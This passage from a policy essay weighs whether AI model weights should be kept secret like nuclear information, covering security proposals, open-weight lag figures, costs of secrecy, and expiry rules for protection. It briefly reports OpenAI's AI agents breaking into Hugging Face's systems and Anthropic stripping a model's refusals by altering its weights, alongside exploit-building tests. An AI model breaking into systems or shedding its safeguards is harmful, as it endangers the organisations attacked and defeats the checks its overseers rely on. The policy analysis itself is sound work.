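Hendrycks and colleagues mainly want better security for model weights. Companies would restrict access to the weights, and the government would help them vet employees and warn them about spies. The paper also proposes an international agreement against releasing the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist. A government could adopt this narrow publication ban without classifying anything.

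Wasil and colleagues also want security, along with government inspectors stationed inside AI companies. A June 2026 presidential memo also tells agencies to guard the most advanced models and their data centers from foreign adversaries, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

A state-run project would combine security with legal secrecy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a "US National Project" in which the government races to build advanced AI and take control of its development worldwide. The government would presumably own the weights, so officials could classify them under existing rules.

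Barnett and Scher do not recommend this project. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to build the means to halt dangerous AI development. Secrecy is best suited to preventing misuse, and they judge that a secret national project would reduce that risk from high, under today's light regulation, to low. But in their view the project would also raise the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule, and the risk of losing control of AI would be high in both cases.

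None of these proposals would make every capable private model secret from creation. Zhang and Henderson asked whether the Atomic Energy Act already does this to some models, and they mostly want the government to tell developers where the limits are.

### The case against a strict default

A default that prevented open release would hurt safety research. The British government's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to weights. A researcher testing whether retraining can remove a model's safeguards has to retrain the model, which she can't do by sending it questions. Under a strict default, she would need permission from the developer or the government, and either might refuse critics.

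Control over access can also distort competition. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* (2026) reports that roughly 100 organizations had approved access to restricted American models by August 2026, but that nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. De Mooy argues that smaller companies, researchers and advocacy groups will never be able to negotiate for access. The June 2026 executive order also sets no criteria for choosing "trusted partners", according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*.

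Officials might also use this power to punish companies they dislike. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, raised that possibility in a comment reported in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The article notes that the Defense Department had already labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defense contractors from using its technology, and that Anthropic had sued. These complaints concern access to models, not weights, but a secrecy rule would give officials even more control over who may work with a company's product.

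Hickok's objection about public oversight applies more to secret tests than to secret weights. The government could publish summaries of its test criteria and results without releasing the weights.

Defenders may also need open models. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated because criminals can change tactics within a week, which is faster than a hospital can.

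Defenders often don't need a closed model's weights, because they can use the model through its owner's servers. But the owner may block requests that involve hacking, or the government may force the model offline, as it did with Fable 5 in June 2026. An open-weight model on a defender's own computers keeps working in both cases.

Most of these objections are much stronger against a ban on open release than against better security at companies that already keep their weights private. Outsiders cannot download those weights now, so they would lose little if the companies protected them better.

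### Six differences between weights and nuclear secrets

| | Nuclear weapons information | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Often an idea or measurement that a person can remember | A file of up to terabytes |
| Ownership | Mostly the government | Mostly private companies |
| Commercial use | Little for weapon designs, more for reactors and enrichment | Central to the owner's business |
| Independent reproduction | Usually takes years | Rivals often match a model's abilities within months |
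| Physical bottleneck | Fissile material, needed for every bomb | Advanced chips, needed most for training |
| Useful life of secrecy | Sometimes decades | Often until comparable weights are public |

Technical measures can do more to protect model weights than they could to protect nuclear ideas, which leaves less for the law to add. A physicist could have given away the wartime result about graphite in one sentence, but nobody can memorize a model's weights, so a thief has to copy the file. At 10 million bits per second, copying two terabytes would take about eighteen and a half days. A company that limits outgoing traffic and watches for large transfers therefore has a good chance of noticing the theft, though an insider who can reach the storage hardware could avoid the network.

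This advantage does not extend to the ideas behind a model. Hendrycks and colleagues list research ideas alongside weights as information that needs protection, but an engineer who remembers a better training method can take it to a new employer. A rule limited to weights would not stop her, and extending it to her ideas would bring back the problems of the Atomic Energy Act, under which a physicist's own notes can become illegal to share.

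Compulsory secrecy is more disruptive when private companies own what is being kept secret. The government created most nuclear secrets, and it usually got companies to accept secrecy by offering them something in return, such as data or a market. Without such an exchange, AI companies might avoid developing abilities that would make their models secret, much as the companies without government contracts in Gross's study moved away from the affected fields. This would benefit the public if the ability were designing viruses, but not if it were repairing insecure software.

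Commercial use creates a way for information to leak that hardly existed for weapon designs. A company earns money by letting customers query its model, and the answers reveal something about the model. Nevo said there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its weights. According to Tschirhart and Stockton, researchers have recovered parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries.

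Rivals can also copy a model's abilities through distillation, which guarding the weights file does not prevent. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's models. Several leading Chinese companies deny that distillation explains their progress.

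The need for chips is less of an obstacle to someone who steals AI weights than the need for fissile material is to someone who steals a bomb design. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips the way they treat enriched uranium, with licenses, inventories and inspections. But stealing weights lets a thief skip training, the stage that needs the most chips, so it is more like stealing plutonium than stealing a bomb design.

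The thief still needs chips to run the model for many users, but this is becoming less of an obstacle. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the best models within a year or less.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The usefulness of keeping weights secret depends on how soon someone publishes an equally capable model. Researchers measure this lag by finding when a closed model first matched an open-weight model's score. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general ability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

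The table adds AISI's figures and three later ones, from Barry's Epoch AI analysis, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*; Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*; and Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

| Date | Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | About 3 months |
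| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking skills | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking skills | 6 to 7 months |
| November 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Chinese models, many of them open-weight | Perhaps as much as 9 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Model scores over time | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 days for Amazon Ergo |

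These figures do not show a clear trend, because the researchers used different tests. The nine-month figure is partly a forecast. Tom's Hardware expected Chinese developers to fall further behind as the United States tightened its rules on renting chips in Asia and American companies got better at blocking distillation. A few weeks later, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, only about three months behind.

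Published benchmarks may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the gap with closed models is almost twice as large as the public tests show. If the same correction applied to Epoch AI's four-month estimate, the lag would be nearly eight months. Some private tests may exaggerate the gap, according to the analysis, because testers run open models through outside services that don't always run them well.

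An average can also miss sudden jumps. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking ability that AISI had measured. AISI cautioned that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would make similar advances. In July, the joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 still performed well below the newest closed models.

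Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, came much closer on one test. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that the model built working attacks on the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The lag on that test was about four months. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger of open ones, but its comparison is specific enough for others to check.

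If open-weight developers keep up this pace, keeping one company's weights secret will delay public access to comparable abilities by three to nine months. That is less than the one year for which the Defense Science Board thought the Pentagon could count on keeping a vital secret, and far less than the several years by which secrecy may have delayed France's hydrogen bomb program.

Even a lag of a few months can be valuable. AISI describes it as time for defenders to use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. The lag would probably grow if China joined an agreement against releasing the most dangerous models, and it would shrink if thieves regularly published the best weights.

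A model that can help someone make a virus is just as dangerous after ten other models can do the same, but keeping its weights secret then prevents less harm.

### Which costs would recur?

The harms documented in the nuclear and wider classification systems fall into three groups when applied to weights.

| | Documented cost | What it would mean for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to recur | Officials keep harmless material secret because releasing it brings them only risk | Reviewers leave harmless models under the default |
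| Likely to recur | Other inventors build on secret work later than they otherwise would | Outside researchers cannot test or improve covered models |
| Likely to recur | Outsiders cannot correct official mistakes | Nobody independent can check which models are really dangerous |
| Depends on legal classification | Clearances, background checks and secure networks | Engineers without clearances have to stop work |
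| Depends on legal classification | Secrecy spreads to documents that repeat a secret | Every retrained version of a secret model may become secret too |
| Depends on legal classification | Leaked information stays secret | Cleared experts cannot openly discuss a file that criminals already have |
| Does not transfer | Page-by-page review of old records | Weights have no pages to read |
| Does not transfer | People never receive warnings about dangers to their health | Weights contain no warning that a member of the public could read |

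The harms in the first group come mainly from making secrecy the default, so a government could cause them without formally classifying anything. For example, a law that forbade publication until an official approved it would give that official the same reason to delay.

A government could avoid most of the second group by requiring security without classifying anything. Clearances would be especially disruptive. Tschirhart and Stockton report that a standard government background check can take months or years, and that by some measures nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China.

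The last two costs do not apply to the weights, but the second could easily recur in the records about them. If a company discovers that its model has helped someone attack a hospital's computers, the hospital needs to know. A secrecy rule that covered test results and incident reports as well as weights could hide such dangers from the people at risk, as secrecy hid the release of radioactive iodine from Hanford. Officials could publish a warning without revealing how the attack worked.

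### What would too little protection cost?

Officials who protect a harmless model for too long can still release it, though they can't recover the research lost in the meantime. Nobody can undo the leak of a dangerous model. Hendrycks and colleagues think releasing such a model publicly would probably be worse than a rival superpower stealing it, because terrorists are far more likely than governments to make biological weapons.

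Experiments with open-weight models show what people can do with a model that nobody supervises. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn public security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Kumari reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of the model combined two known flaws into an attack after eight hours of work, which cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of a person's attention. Anthropic also weakened the model's refusals by altering its weights, while leaving most of its other abilities intact.

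These results may overstate the danger, since an attack that works in a laboratory may fail against a well-defended organization. AISI notes that its simulated networks lack active defenders. But the tests used models that anyone can download, and a thief who stole a better model could do more.

To separate the value of security from the value of legal secrecy, suppose that the theft of a model would do 1,000 units of harm and that the company's existing precautions leave a 5 percent chance of theft.

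| Measure | Its own cost | Chance of theft afterwards | Expected harm it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better security | 15 | 2% | 3% × 1,000 = 30 |
| Classification on top of better security | 20 | 1.5% | 0.5% × 1,000 = 5 |

Better security is worthwhile here, but classification costs four times as much as the harm it prevents. If the theft would do 10,000 units of harm, classification would prevent 50 of those units and would also be worth its cost. People who expect a catastrophe from stolen weights can therefore reasonably support legal secrecy even if it adds little protection.

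The illustration leaves out owners who publish the weights on purpose. Security measures cannot prevent that, but a narrow publication ban could, without the burdens of classification.

### Can better rules prevent a backlog?

The National Research Council's advice to guard a few narrow subjects strictly is difficult to apply to weights, because nobody can pick out the dangerous ones in a file, so officials would have to restrict whole models. They could start with a threshold for the amount of computation used in training, which a developer knows in advance. De Mooy accepts such a threshold as a first screen but not as a definition of danger. The usual American threshold is 10^26 operations, and the European Union's is 10^25. Developers can stay under the threshold by training more efficiently, or add dangerous skills afterwards with little computation. A sensible rule would therefore cover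 models above the threshold only until tests showed that they lacked specified abilities, and would let officials test smaller models that looked suspicious.

De Mooy also wants officials to publish the thresholds. Export rules have long included public thresholds for encryption and computer hardware, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. Publication lets a developer predict whether a rule will cover its model, and lets outsiders notice if officials treat one company more harshly than another. It also lets developers design models to stay just below the threshold, which is another reason to combine the computation limit with tests whose questions remain secret.

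She proposes a time limit for the government's reviews of models before release. After that, the developer could release the model unless officials cited a legal power to restrict it further and explained why. A time limit would also work for a rule that keeps weights secret by default. Clinton's 25-year rule for old records was similar.

An expiry date can keep the backlog of secret models from growing. Suppose the weights of ten models become secret by default each year, and reviewers have time for only six, all of which they release. The backlog then grows by four models a year. If secrecy instead expires after six months and officials never renew it, five models are secret at any time (ten a year times half a year).

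| After | Models that have entered | Still covered, no expiry | Still covered, six-month expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 4 | About 5 |
| 2 years | 20 | 8 | About 5 |
| 3 years | 30 | 12 | About 5 |
| 5 years | 50 | 20 | About 5 |

Expiry does not help at first, since the two systems cover the same number of models after fifteen months. It works only if renewal takes some effort. If officials renewed protection for two of each year's ten models for another six months, about six models would be covered at a time. If they renewed everything automatically and released nothing, all 50 models would still be covered after five years, which is more than without expiry.

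Someone other than the developer or the security agency that wants the restriction should therefore decide whether to renew it. A developer may want its model released too early or, if secrecy keeps out competitors, too late. The agency will take the blame for a leak but not for lost research. De Mooy proposes that developers be able to appeal to a different government authority. The panel that hears classification appeals has often overruled agencies, which suggests that outside reviewers reach different conclusions. But reviewers need technical expertise, and Hendrycks and colleagues think most government agencies lack the knowledge to keep up with AI safeguards. The inspectors whom Wasil and colleagues want to place inside companies could give reviewers evidence that the developer had not selected.

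Outside researchers could study covered weights on secure premises without taking a copy away. Gross's results for wartime contractors, who could share secrets with permission, offer some support for this arrangement. But a researcher who applied for a clearance when a model appeared might still be waiting when the model's six months ran out, so the government would have to clear researchers in advance. Many of the best researchers might never qualify, and each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak.

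De Mooy would also require yearly public statistics on how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided. If officials repeatedly failed to report, their authority would lapse or return to Congress for renewal. ISOO's experience with unreliable classification figures is a reason to keep these statistics simple.

Letting protection expire could release something dangerous. In the illustration, four of the ten models each year lose protection without a review. If one in ten models is dangerous and reviewers choose which to examine at random, an average of 0.4 dangerous models a year, or two in five years, would lose protection they would have kept under a default without expiry. Reviewers could reduce that number by examining the most capable models first.

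Once legal protection ended, a company could publish its weights or keep guarding them. By then an open-weight model might already offer similar abilities, if open-weight models continue to lag by about four to seven months. Such an equivalent is least likely to exist for a model that has just made an unusual jump, as Mythos Preview did in April 2026. If the reviewer fails to renew protection for such a model in time and its owner publishes the weights, no later decision can make them secret again.
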